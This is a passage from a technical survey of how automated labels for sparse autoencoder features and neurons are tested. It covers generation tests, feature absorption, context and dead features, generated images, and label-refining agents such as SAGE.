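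Studies that agree on all of these points can still report different pass rates. For residual-stream features of Llama 3.1 8B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that 30% of Neuronpedia's labels pass the comparison of means. *SAEExplainer* reports 49% and 56% for its two layers, using the same rule, the same family of SAEs and the same labelling model. The 30% figure is an average over all 32 layers, and the studies also used different models to generate the texts, Gemini 1.5 Pro for the first and GPT-5.4 mini for the second. Either difference could explain the gap, and the published numbers are not enough to separate their effects.

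This limits what one can learn by comparing results from different papers. Huang and colleagues reported a precision of 0.64, but they chose the very best labels and counted any activation above zero. Han and colleagues reported 0.30, but they took features at random and required at least half of the maximum activation. Both differences favor a higher figure for Huang and colleagues, so the gap doesn't show that labels have got worse since 2023 or that SAE features are harder to describe than neurons.

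Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons between studies, provided that the features, the generator and the rule stay the same. Such comparisons suggest that stronger models write better labels, and that labels written from activating passages do better on this test than labels written from output tokens alone. Transluce's selection also improved scores in a within-study comparison, although the cause is less certain.

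The relation between the two kinds of score is harder to establish. Measuring it well would require running the generation test, with a single rule, on features from the whole range of simulation or detection scores. Huang and colleagues tested only features at the top of the range, Puri and colleagues tested labels that had already passed a selection, and Han and colleagues report averages by layer. The missing study would not be expensive. At Puri and colleagues' estimate of $0.0012 per feature, the test texts for 10,000 features would cost about $12, and the simulation scores would add about $47 at EleutherAI's 2024 prices.

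## Whether the label, the feature or the generator is at fault

When a feature doesn't activate on a text written from its label, the label may misdescribe the feature, the feature may miss some cases of its concept, or the generator may have written a text that doesn't fit the label. The score is the same in all three cases, but the fix is to rewrite the label in the first, retrain the SAE in the second and use a better generator in the third.

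Comparing the generated text with the label, and with the passages on which the feature does fire, can separate these explanations. Suppose a feature labeled "fruit" fires on mentions of watermelons.

| Text on which the feature is silent | Fits the label? | Resembles the activating passages? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The new office chairs came on Tuesday." | No | No | Generator |
| "She peeled an orange on the train." | Yes | No | Label |
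| "They served watermelon at the picnic." | Yes | Yes | Feature |

Huang and colleagues made only the first comparison, by removing invalid sentences by hand, so the generator can explain little of why their average precision was only 0.64. That comparison is nearly enough for neurons because, as Tian and colleagues point out, a neuron is part of the model itself, so a mismatch between neuron and label counts against the label. An SAE feature is only an approximation learned by a second network, possibly badly, so a mismatch may be the fault of the feature instead.

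Saying that the feature is at fault assumes there is a concept it should track. Changing the label to "watermelons, except at picnics" would remove the third failure, but that label would be useless.

### Texts written from examples

Tian and colleagues removed the label from the test. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts from a corpus, ten from the strongest activations and five from a weighted sample. Each excerpt has ten tokens on either side of a token where the feature fires. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the excerpts with the active tokens marked and asked it to write new texts that keep what the excerpts have in common and vary only in the ways the excerpts vary. Sensitivity is the share of about ten new texts on which the feature fires at all.

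Excerpts can give a generator information that a label leaves out. One feature in the paper fires on "resource" in C function names and in programmers' questions about resource folders. The generator was given these excerpts and wrote more code and a question about configuring a Python web application. It might well have written about oil and timber if it had been given only the label "the word *resource*".

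The generator may copy a feature's own examples, which would naturally activate the feature. Tian and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens that two texts share, counting only runs that end on an activating token. The generator borrowed short phrases but seldom longer ones. A generated text and an excerpt shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two excerpts of the same feature. Runs of two or more were slightly more common in the generated texts, at 20.8% against 18.0%.

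The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features from the Gemma Scope collection, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well on sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (about 2%) with 0.2 or less. The interpretability score, a form of detection, correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24), so it would not have identified these features. Other features had high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. This seemed to come mainly from noise in the automated scoring, because those features made sense when the researchers looked at them.

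To test whether the generator was at fault when a text failed to activate its feature, Tian and colleagues showed people excerpts that did activate the feature beside one further text and asked how closely the text resembled them. The raters judged 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature, 24 real activating excerpts and 16 texts written for some other feature, without knowing which was which. They called 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real excerpts "indistinguishable" from the excerpts shown, and called only one failed text "unrelated". They rated every text written for another feature as unrelated or weakly related, so they were not just rating every text as similar.

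This is good evidence that bad writing causes few of the failures in these features, all of which had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. But with only 24 real excerpts, the 95% interval around 83% runs from 64% to 93%, and at least one author was among the raters. People may also overlook a difference that the feature responds to, such as the position of the target token. In about 30% of the new texts, five or fewer tokens precede the one meant to activate the feature. These texts failed more often than the rest, though most still activated it. Eight features with interpretability scores above 0.9 never fired on their new texts, in three cases possibly because the texts opened with the target words.

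Even so, these results differ greatly from those of label-based tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that 57% of labels for residual-stream features in the same model passed their comparison of means. An SAE feature usually passes that comparison if it fires on one of five matching sentences, so for roughly four labels in ten, no matching sentence activated the feature. Tian and colleagues found that the average feature fired on at least 85% of its texts, even in the widest SAEs.

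Some of this gap comes from selection. Tian and colleagues dropped features that fired too rarely or stopped firing on their own shortened excerpts, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they had sampled. If most of the dropped features would have failed, selection could account for the whole gap.

A pilot experiment by Tian and colleagues is less open to this objection. When they added automated labels to the prompt alongside the excerpts, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. An accurate label should have helped, or at worst made no difference. After reading some of the texts, they concluded that the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise. They don't report the size of the drop, but the drop and the high scores for texts written from excerpts together suggest that imprecise labels cause a large part of the failures in the generation test.

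### Features that miss their own concept

Another way to rule out the generator as the cause of a failure is to test only on text written by people. In a July 2024 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Jermyn and Batson tested features of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic had earlier presented under names such as "transit infrastructure". For each of four concepts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 existing passages from 0 to 10. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to test. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions did not activate on most passages in which their concept was present, even highly relevant ones. The tourist feature did not activate anywhere in a passage about Angkor Wat.

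These results look much worse than those of Tian and colleagues, but the standard is different. Turner and his co-authors compared the features with broad concepts that people had attached to them, while Tian and colleagues compared each feature with its own examples. A feature that fires on one kind of writing about brains could fail the first comparison and pass the second. Turner and his co-authors therefore attribute the poor results partly to the names. They also describe other features that fired on some of the missed passages, including one that fires close to the word "brain", where the original feature is often silent. Several features may each cover part of one broad concept.

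Sometimes the division is arbitrary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified a cause called feature absorption, which arises when one concept always implies another. Tian and colleagues give the example of "math" and "algebra", where a feature for mathematics can fail to activate on algebra because a narrower algebra feature activates instead.

The reason lies in how SAEs are trained. Let $m$ be the direction in the model's activity that stands for mathematics and $g$ the direction for whatever sets algebra apart from the rest of mathematics, with both of length 1 and at right angles. On a text about algebra, the activity is $m+g$. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

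$$m+g \;=\; 1\cdot m + 1\cdot g \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{m+g}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The first way uses a mathematics feature and an algebra feature, with activations that add up to 2. The second uses a single algebra feature whose direction already includes mathematics, with an activation of about 1.41. Both rebuild the activity perfectly, but training penalises active features, so the second incurs a smaller penalty. It has no disadvantage on other texts, because algebra never occurs without mathematics. The mathematics feature still fires on a text about geometry, so the SAE ends up with a feature that seems to mean "mathematics" but doesn't fire on algebra.

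Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy SAE with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. After they changed the data so that the second concept occurred only with the first, the first concept's feature fired only when the second concept was absent.

The researchers then found it in Gemma 2 2B. One feature seems to detect words that start with S, but it does not fire on "short", which the model can spell. A feature for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction overlaps only slightly with the direction for an initial S, about a fifth as much as the first feature's does. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. After the researchers removed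 the initial-S part of its direction, the effect was no longer significant.

Absorption turned up in every SAE tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

In a generation test, absorption shows up as scattered failures among successful texts. A generator given the label "mathematics" might write three of its ten texts about algebra, and the feature would score 7 out of 10 even though all ten texts fit the label and are well written. To find the cause, a researcher has to check which other features fire on the three failures. Kim and colleagues describe an example in Gemma 2 9B, where one feature fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. Both labels looked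 faithful until one of the experts in the study read the two features' excerpts side by side.

Absorption may also help explain why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider SAEs. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after they adjusted for how often features fire, and sensitivity also fell with width in seven types of SAE, including one designed to cope better with large dictionaries. SAEs that let fewer features fire at once also had lower sensitivity, as we would expect from absorption. But nobody has shown how many of these misses come from absorption. Sensitivity was almost unrelated to how closely a feature's direction matched its nearest neighbour's. This is weak evidence against absorption, because the "short" feature overlapped so little with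 the direction for an initial S.

### Setting written text beside natural text

To diagnose the fault, Puri and colleagues give each label four scores. Clarity uses the generation test and measures how well the feature's activations distinguish ordinary sentences from texts written to fit the label. Two other scores use only natural text. GPT-4o mini reads 500 existing sentences, 50 of them drawn from those that activate the feature most strongly, and answers "no", "partly" or "clearly" to whether each expresses the label's concept. The scores exclude sentences rated "partly".

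Responsiveness applies the Clarity formula to these sentences, so it is high if those that express the concept have the higher activations. Purity asks whether strong activations are reserved for the concept. It is the average precision,

$$\text{AP}=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of sentences above the $j$-th activation threshold that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept sentences that lie above it. Here the feature is the detector and the concept the truth, so precision and recall have the opposite meanings from those used for labels above.

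The fourth score, Faithfulness, concerns the model's output. Puri and colleagues multiply the feature's activation by factors from −50 to 50, let the model continue some ordinary sentences, and measure the share of continuations that express the concept. $R_{\max}$ is the largest share across these factors, and $R_0$ is the share when the feature is switched off. Faithfulness is $(R_{\max}-R_0)/(1-R_0)$, or zero if this is negative. It can show that a feature influences what the model writes, but it does little to explain why the feature did not activate on a given text.

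The most useful pattern is low Clarity with high Responsiveness and Purity. The clearest case is the "belt" feature, which has low Clarity because it fires only on "under someone's belt". The natural sentences that activate it most strongly contain the word "belt", so GPT-4o mini classifies them as examples of the concept, and Responsiveness and Purity are both high. The label describes something present when the feature fires but omits a necessary condition. Another feature, labeled as the token "self" in object-oriented programming, has a Responsiveness of 0.93 and a Purity of 0.81 but low Clarity, because it fires on only some instances of "self".

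A feature can score high on natural sentences without firing on most natural mentions of belts. Puri and colleagues choose the 500 sentences by activation, and sentences about leather belts are so rare that the 450 weaker ones may not include any. A feature would also get this pattern of scores if the label were right but the generator wrote poor texts, so someone still has to read the texts to rule that out.

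When all three activation scores are low, the label may be wrong or the feature may have no coherent concept. Puri and colleagues traced some low natural scores to how they had split their corpus into single sentences. This removed the line breaks, so their labelling model was never given the input that activates features for new lines. It labelled one such feature "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". When only Purity is low, the feature usually also responds to something the label omits. For example, one Llama neuron's label, about names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna", scores well on Clarity and Responsiveness, but its Purity is close to zero because the neuron also fires on "is" and certain code patterns.

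The averages below come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. "Own" labels are those that Puri and colleagues wrote from activating sentences.

| Labels tested | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, own labels | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, own labels | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, own labels | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
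| SAE with 16,000 features, Neuronpedia labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, Neuronpedia labels | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The smaller SAE scores higher than the neurons on both natural scores but lower on Clarity. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with low Clarity and moderate to high natural scores, much like the "belt" feature. They explain this by saying that SAE features represent narrower concepts, so a slightly inaccurate label misses them altogether.

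The table also tests the labels' effect more cleanly, because it compares two sets of labels using the same SAE and generator. Replacing Neuronpedia's labels with the paper's own raised Clarity by 0.14 for the smaller SAE and by 0.17 for the larger one, so at least that much of the shortfall came from the older labels.

Widening an SAE seems to harm its labels more than its features. Going from 16,000 to 65,000 features lowered Clarity by 0.11 or 0.14, depending on the labels. Tian and colleagues, who used no labels, found that sensitivity fell by only about 0.07 over a sixteenfold increase in width. Clarity and sensitivity are nearly the same quantity for SAE features, the share of generated texts on which the feature fires. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the studies cover different layers and ranges of width, and Tian and colleagues' filters removed more features from the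 wider SAEs.

### Features with no concept to describe

Kim and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where the fault lies. Three interpretability researchers used the group's software to sort all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, looking at 20 excerpts per feature and labels from three language models. Each researcher put 45% to 51% of the features in the "well-explained" group. Of the remainder, they put 84% to 90% in categories for faults in the SAE, almost all of them as "noisy activation", meaning that the excerpts had no coherent pattern. They found a pattern that the labels had missed in only 5% to 9% of all features.

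Most of these verdicts came from a classifier. Each researcher assigned a final category to about 100 features by hand, and the software extended those judgements to the other 16,000 or so. Against a more careful reference set, the extended verdicts had an average F1 across the categories of only 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the hand judgements. The hand judgements also favour noise over a missed pattern, but less strongly, by 61 verdicts to 20. Even they don't give a reliable rate for either, because the software had steered the researchers towards ambiguous features.

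A feature may be classed as "noisy" partly because the observer failed to find the right explanation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features, and features best understood by their effect on the output, could end up in this category. A label that listed two unrelated triggers would describe a polysemantic feature correctly.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) suggests that the labels are often at fault. A trained model wrote explanations of features, and a language-model judge compared them with existing automated labels. Of the cases the judge counted as errors, the paper attributes 43.5% to poor existing labels, 27% to genuine mistakes by the trained model, 18% to features that fire too rarely to characterise well, and 11% to the judge's own errors. Bad labels are bound to be over-represented among these disagreements, so the 43.5% is not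 an estimate of how many labels are bad overall.

The studies conflict less than they appear to, because they examined different features. Tian and colleagues' raters saw only features with high interpretability scores, which have a recognisable concept that a label can misdescribe. Kim and colleagues included every feature in the SAE, and if a feature has no coherent concept, no short label will pass the generation test. One of their three researchers asked for a way to type in text and see whether the feature fired, to answer questions that a fixed set of excerpts left open.

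## How artificial text distorts the result

Given a feature labeled "names of medicines", a generator might write "Aspirin is a common medicine for headaches." In the text the subject model was trained on, the same word might appear in a forum post ("took 2 aspirin n still cant sleep"), in a list of ingredients, or 900 tokens into the transcript of a trial about something else. The generated sentence is short, tidy and about one thing. It names the concept outright, begins at the first token of the input, and mentions one of the first medicines most people would think of. Any of these differences can change the explanation's score.

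| Written texts are usually | How a good label can fail | How a bad label can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The feature fires only after a longer stretch of text | Unlikely |
| Tidy | The feature fires mainly in forum posts, logs or lists | The feature misses misspelled and abbreviated names, which the test leaves out |
| On a single topic | The feature fires on passing mentions in other text | The feature responds to medicine as a subject, not to the names |
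| Explicit | Unlikely | The feature responds only to a word in the label, such as "medicine" |
| At the start of the input | The name comes before there is any context | The feature fires on almost anything near the start |
| Typical | Unlikely | The feature fires on aspirin and insulin but not on rarer drugs |

There is some direct evidence that artificial texts cluster on typical instances. Tian and colleagues found that 27.9% of pairs of texts written for the same feature shared a run of two or more tokens, compared with 18.0% of pairs of natural excerpts. A generator that has only a label, and no excerpts to imitate, will probably vary its texts even less. Tian and colleagues also found that one request for ten texts gave more variety than several separate requests, perhaps because the generator starts again from the most obvious examples each time. Puri and colleagues make separate requests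 and then remove duplicates, but this leaves near-repetitions in place.

### Features that need more context

The best evidence that short text makes good labels fail is a filter that Tian and colleagues had to apply before their main experiment. They recorded activations on 128-token passages, then cut each passage to the active token and the ten tokens on either side. Many features no longer fired on their shortened excerpts. They therefore kept a feature only if they could find 15 activating excerpts in two million tokens of text and at least 90% of those excerpts still activated it after the cut. They report excluding an average of 35% of features for the smaller SAEs, and from 51% to 79% for Gemma Scope.

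The first condition removes rare features, and the second removes features that depend on the missing text. An appendix to the paper makes it possible to separate these two effects. The researchers started with 2,500 features for each Gemma Scope SAE. Rarity presumably explains the first drop in the table.

| Features in the SAE | Sampled | Left after the first condition | Left after the second | Share lost at the second |
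|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,500 | 2,336 | 1,144 | 51.0% |
| 131,000 | 2,500 | 2,438 | 990 | 59.4% |
| 262,000 | 2,500 | 2,381 | 798 | 66.6% |
| 524,000 | 2,500 | 2,339 | 629 | 73.2% |
| 1 million | 2,500 | 2,278 | 485 | 78.8% |

Rarity removed less than a tenth of the features in every case. Nearly all of the loss came from shortening the text.

The second condition is strict, however. With 15 excerpts, a feature has to fire on at least 14, so two failures exclude it. Even if every feature had an 80% chance of firing on each shortened excerpt, the filter would remove 83% of the features. The 79% therefore shows only that most features lose some of their activations on short text, not that four-fifths of them are silent on it.

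The appendix also reports that average sensitivity across 112 smaller SAEs was 0.83 before the second condition was applied and 0.98 after, which implies an average of about 0.55 for the features it removed. These features, which stop firing when a real passage is cut short, therefore also fail to fire on nearly half of the texts that GPT-4.1 mini wrote for them. Some of them probably need more preceding text. Others may fire unreliably, so that any change to the passage can stop them from firing. Both kinds would lower the score of a correct label in a test of labels.

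These figures also limit how many failures short text can explain. If the average sensitivity of all features is 0.83, at most 17% of them can be silent on every text written for them. But 43% of the labels for residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B failed Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, generally because no matching sentence activated the feature. Both studies used short texts, so most of the gap between 17% and 43% must have another cause, most likely imprecise labels. The comparison is rough because the SAEs differ, and Gemma Scope's SAEs lost more features when texts were shortened than the smaller ones did.

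### Features that fire on unnatural input

Artificial text can also activate a feature that ordinary text never activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied "dead" features, which never activate in the corpus that Neuronpedia uses. In some SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, 29% of features are dead. They sampled 1,850 dead features and tried to activate each one with 1,600 prompts. Gemini wrote 150 of the prompts as sentences, using labels based on the feature's effect on the output. The other 1,450 were strings of one to 32 tokens, picked at random from those the feature promotes or suppresses.

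At least one prompt worked for 576 features. The success rate was 62% for features from the residual stream but only 9% for those from MLP blocks. For 423 of the 576 features (73%), the successful prompt was a single token after the special marker that opens every input. It was a written sentence for only 70 (12%).

Some of these features are probably alive but rare. Neuronpedia's corpus for this model has about 4.7 million tokens, so a feature that fires once in ten million tokens would more likely than not never fire there. One revived feature promotes words about games and players. It fired on a line about "player agency" and "branching narratives", which could easily come from a real article on game design.

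The corpus has 36,864 passages, so at most that many different tokens appear directly after the opening marker, while Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000. A feature could respond to thousands of tokens in that position without ever firing in the corpus. If such a token is also a common word, the corpus contains it many times in the middle of a passage, and the feature never fired there. The unusual position must then be part of what activates the feature. A label that mentions only the word would be wrong for nearly all real text, yet it would pass a test made up of the word alone or short phrases that begin with it.

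Whole sentences are safer than single tokens. Each feature was tested on 150 sentences, and these revived fewer than 4% of the sampled dead features, though the share could be higher if features that fired on both kinds of prompt were counted only under single tokens. A feature also counted as revived if it fired on just one of 1,600 prompts. An ordinary generation test uses only five or ten texts, and a dead feature would rarely fire on several of them.

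Liu and colleagues use the same kind of unnatural input on purpose. Their agent, DAFI, can look for evidence by "short-context token probing". DAFI places almost every token in the vocabulary in a short template, such as after the opening marker or after "The", and records which tokens activate the feature. It then writes a label from the results and scores the label only on full texts, in the usual way.

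For 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, one set of labels started from single tokens in one template and another from Neuronpedia's passages. Texts matching the initial labels activated the feature 68% of the time for the template set and 84% for the passage set. After the agent revised both sets, these figures rose to 85% and 92%, and rejection of near-miss texts was about equal, at 93% and 91%. Single tokens are therefore a usable starting point but a poorer guide than passages to what activates a feature inside a sentence. In an extreme case, one feature fired on nothing until the agent put "Despite" before each token.

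Probing also finds triggers that a corpus sample lacks. One feature responds strongly to `endforeach`, a keyword that closes a loop in PHP. It was among the top two tokens in all six templates of an early trial, yet none of Neuronpedia's example passages for the feature contains it. Probing a single feature also takes less input than running the corpus, about 0.6 million tokens on average against 4.7 million. But probing all 100 features took 86% more tokens than the corpus, because one pass through the corpus covers every feature.

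Another of the paper's examples is more worrying than Liu and colleagues suggest. Neuronpedia has 45 example passages for a feature in layer 18, and most of them show it firing on the English word "the". Probing found 22 other tokens that activate it, including "InThe" and the Italian *nel*, *nella* and *nei*, which mean "in the". The agent's most specific label was about Italian words of this kind, and it scored a perfect 1.0 on both matching and near-miss texts. The label is right about Italian, but in English text where the feature is active, it mostly fires on "the", and the score doesn't reflect this. The near-miss texts can't have included the English phrases that activate the feature, or the label would have lost points.

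### Generated pictures

Researchers who study image models have compared artificial and natural inputs more directly, because they have large collections of photographs with known contents. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the generation test to pictures. It gives a neuron's label to a text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL, then runs the generated pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network under study. One score is the share of generated-control pairs in which the generated picture has the higher activation. The other is the difference between the two sets' average activations, divided by the standard deviation among the controls.

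One study tested whether networks respond differently to generated pictures and real photographs, using neurons whose correct label is known. The output layer of an image classifier has one neuron for each class, such as "coffee mug". For 50 classes in each of four networks, the study compared 50 generated pictures per class with real photographs of the same class. The generated pictures produced slightly higher activations in all four networks, but the difference was small compared with the spread between classes. We would expect higher activations if the generator draws typical examples, such as mugs seen from the front in good light.

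Each neuron was also scored with pictures generated for randomly chosen classes. The correct labels won 98% to 99% of pairs on average, and the random labels won 44% to 49%. If the networks had been responding to the generated look of the pictures, the random labels would also have scored well above 50%.

These results are reassuring, but they come from an easy case. The classes are mostly objects that are simple to draw, and each output neuron was trained to recognise exactly the class in its label. Hidden neurons are harder. One labelling method, MILAN, often gives them labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", and its labels did little better than chance. Kopf and colleagues suspect that MILAN scored poorly largely because the image generator failed to draw such things, though they add that an explanation should be understandable to begin with. The wording of the image request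 also affected the results. Asking for a close-up worked well for objects, but a plain "photo of" worked better for scenes.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing labels for neurons and SAE features in image networks, and scored the labels on both generated pictures and real photographs. On generated pictures, the paper's own method did best. Its labels produced an average activation of about 41% of the unit's known maximum, against 37% for Linear Explanations. The score on real photographs was the correlation between a unit's activation and a second model's rating of how well each photograph fits the label. Linear Explanations led on this score, 27.6% to 24.2%. The reversal may not be due to the generated pictures, because the two scores also measure different things. The first depends only on strong activations, while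 the second depends on the whole range of activations, which Linear Explanations uses to fit its labels. For pictures of skin lesions, no suitable generator was available, so the paper used only the score on real images.

Generated images can also serve as contrasts when a model writes the label. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, trained a generator to produce pairs of images that ideally differ only in the concept a feature represents. They showed these pairs to GPT-4.1, which wrote a label, and then measured how well the label predicted the feature's activity on held-out images. For faces, the generated pairs gave slightly better labels than random negative images, with an F1 of 67.2% against 65.9%, although the random negatives did better with a second labelling model. The generated pairs did much worse for microscope images of tissue,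 at 60.5% against 68.4%, and somewhat worse for satellite images, at 65.2% against 69.6%.

Meissen and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of concept. One can remove glasses from a face without changing the rest, but it isn't clear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. The difference may also have a simpler cause, since artificial contrasts helped only with the faces, and the faces were the only test images that were computer-generated.

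### Natural text is not a neutral standard

Real text also comes from particular sources, so a feature's behaviour on it isn't automatically the standard for judging its behaviour on artificial text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single dimensions of the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, and called them neurons. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four sources through the model: questions from the website Quora, two sets of passages from Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences from a source with the highest activations.

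On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to stand for questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each pattern was clear enough that anyone who had looked at only one source would have labeled the neuron confidently. On average, the neurons showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

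Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of those for random directions in BERT's activity, which nobody would expect to have a meaning. They agreed on one in 14% of random sets of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the high rate for random directions to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the top ten in any direction tend to resemble each other. Sentences from each source also occupy their own region, distinct enough that a linear classifier could usually identify which source a sentence came from.

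A generator's output is one more source of text. If it also occupies its own region, a label written from web pages may fail on generated sentences for the same reason that a label written from Quora fails on Wikipedia. That failure would show that the label doesn't hold everywhere, but not that it is wrong about web pages. SAE features are inactive on most text, so they may be less affected than BERT's dense neurons. Still, the Neuronpedia passages for Gemma 2 2B and the control sentences of Puri and colleagues both come from the Pile, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other kinds of text.

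### Remedies and what they cost

The most thorough remedy is to search natural text for passages that fit the label. The July 2024 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread uses this method instead of generation because a model then only has to recognise a concept, whereas to generate a fair sample it would have to produce every way the concept comes up, in the right proportions. To keep the context, the researchers rated snippets of 128 tokens but ran the subject model on 2,048 tokens around each one, and counted a feature as active only if it fired inside the snippet. Short text therefore can't explain why their features missed most of the relevant snippets.

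A search can also find a feature that fits the concept better. A feature that responds to the history of tourist attractions was active in every snippet rated 9 or 10, but the highlighted feature was not active in all of them. A generation test would find the better feature only if someone also recorded every other feature's activity.

Rating 160,000 snippets means reading more than 20 million tokens per concept, about 10,000 times the 2,000 tokens that Puri and colleagues need to write a test set. Even this search found too little text for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and many other SAE features are at least as specific. A search is therefore practical for a few important features but not for a whole dictionary.

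Editing real passages takes much less work. A researcher could take a real shopping list, replace "biscuits" with "ibuprofen", and compare the activation before and after. The passage keeps its length, untidiness and mixture of subjects, so only the edit can explain a change. Ma, Liang and colleagues came close to this by inserting tokens, as did Huang and colleagues by swapping adjectives, though Huang's team used generated sentences. The method probably has the same limits that Meissen and colleagues found with pictures. It suits a concept expressed in a word or phrase, but it is hard to see what one would change in a news report to make it ironic.

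For features that need more context to activate, a tester can put a few hundred tokens of real text before the written sentence and read activations only on the sentence. This requires no extra writing, but putting 500 tokens of context before a 20-token sentence means running 26 times as many tokens through the subject model. The sudden change of subject is also unnatural. Tian and colleagues propose longer excerpts as future work. Meanwhile, their filter could serve as a diagnostic that takes little compute. If a feature stops activating on shortened versions of its own passages, its failures on short written texts shouldn't count against the label, and the tester can write longer texts for it instead of dropping it.

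It is easy to ask a generator for text in different genres, and Puri and colleagues already request different styles and structures. For natural text, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responds to Bolukbasi and colleagues by using example passages from at least two of the Pile's component collections for each neuron. Two is not many, and the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still be misleading if its strongest activations all came from one kind of text. When a model generates the text, its imitation of a careless forum post may also be tidier than a real one.

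Tian and colleagues also checked for copied phrases and had people rate the texts without knowing their origin. The overlap check takes almost no effort but finds only repeated wording, so ten differently worded sentences about aspirin would pass it. The ratings took about a hundred human judgements, which is feasible for a sample of features. However, the raters compared each text with excerpts of about 21 tokens, which are too short to show that a feature depends on something 80 tokens earlier. Without the filter, they would have approved texts that could not activate the feature.

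Another check, suggested by *CoSy*'s random labels, is to use texts that the generator wrote for other labels as controls. These texts are equally short and tidy and start in the same place, so if a feature fires on them as often as on its own matching texts, it is responding to the style. The random pairings of Huang and colleagues already rule out this effect for their sentences. Any test of more than a few features already has these texts, so the only extra work is running them through the subject model.

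## Using failed tests to rewrite labels

A text that fits a label but does not activate the feature is a clue to how to correct the label. Several research groups therefore use the generation test during labelling. A language model proposes one or more labels, writes texts to test them, reads the activations and revises the labels, usually over several rounds.

The most useful texts are those for which the candidate labels predict different activations. Suppose the passages that activate a feature most strongly all contain "can't". At least three labels fit these passages, but they make different predictions about new sentences.

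| Text | "Negative contractions" | "The word *can't*" | "Statements of inability" | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't hear you." | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "They won't sell the house." | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| "She was unable to attend." | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent |

All three labels fit the sentence about hearing, so running it can't distinguish between them. The sentence about the house counts against "negative contractions", and the one about attending counts against "statements of inability". A real test needs several sentences for each prediction, since a feature can fail to activate for reasons unrelated to the label, such as too little context.

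The method dates from the original GPT-2 XL project. Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to a label, then had it revise the label based on the neuron's activations on those texts. OpenAI reported that this raised the labels' simulation scores, which were measured on existing text. The counterexamples therefore guided the revision but were not used to score it. Some later studies used generated texts for both.

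### SAGE and its four outcomes

Han and colleagues turned the idea into a full procedure with their agent, SAGE, which uses GPT-5 at every step. It starts from ten passages that strongly activate the feature and proposes four labels. For each label, GPT-5 writes a test text, SAGE measures the feature's activation on it, and GPT-5 chooses one of four outcomes:

- Accept: the activation is as strong as the label predicts.
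- Reject: repeated tests produce no meaningful activation or keep contradicting the label.
- Refine: the result partly matches, so GPT-5 rewrites the label and tests the new version.
- Refute: the result contradicts the label, but SAGE keeps the label for now and tries a different text to find out why.

"Refute" is a confusing name for an outcome that keeps the label, but the step is sensible because a single text may fail to activate the feature for other reasons. The generator may have written a poor example, or another feature may have absorbed that case. At the end, GPT-5 reviews the evidence, can ask for more tests, and combines the accepted labels, so a polysemantic feature can get a label with two separate parts.

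This is how SAGE narrowed the Qwen3-4B label about "n't" contractions to the ending of "can't". For a Gemma 2 2B feature that responds to code locking constructs, SAGE confirmed activation on Python, C++ and Java code, then tried "He turned the lock on the door", which left the activation at baseline. The final label excludes everyday uses of "lock", and even "Sherlock", which the original label did not.

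Across all 120 features, generative accuracy averaged 0.59 for SAGE's labels, compared with 0.30 for labels written by Neuronpedia's method. SAGE's labels scored higher on this measure in all twelve combinations of model and layer. Predictive accuracy, the simulation score on held-out text, rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71. In Qwen3-4B, generative accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.40, while predictive accuracy rose only from 0.66 to 0.68.

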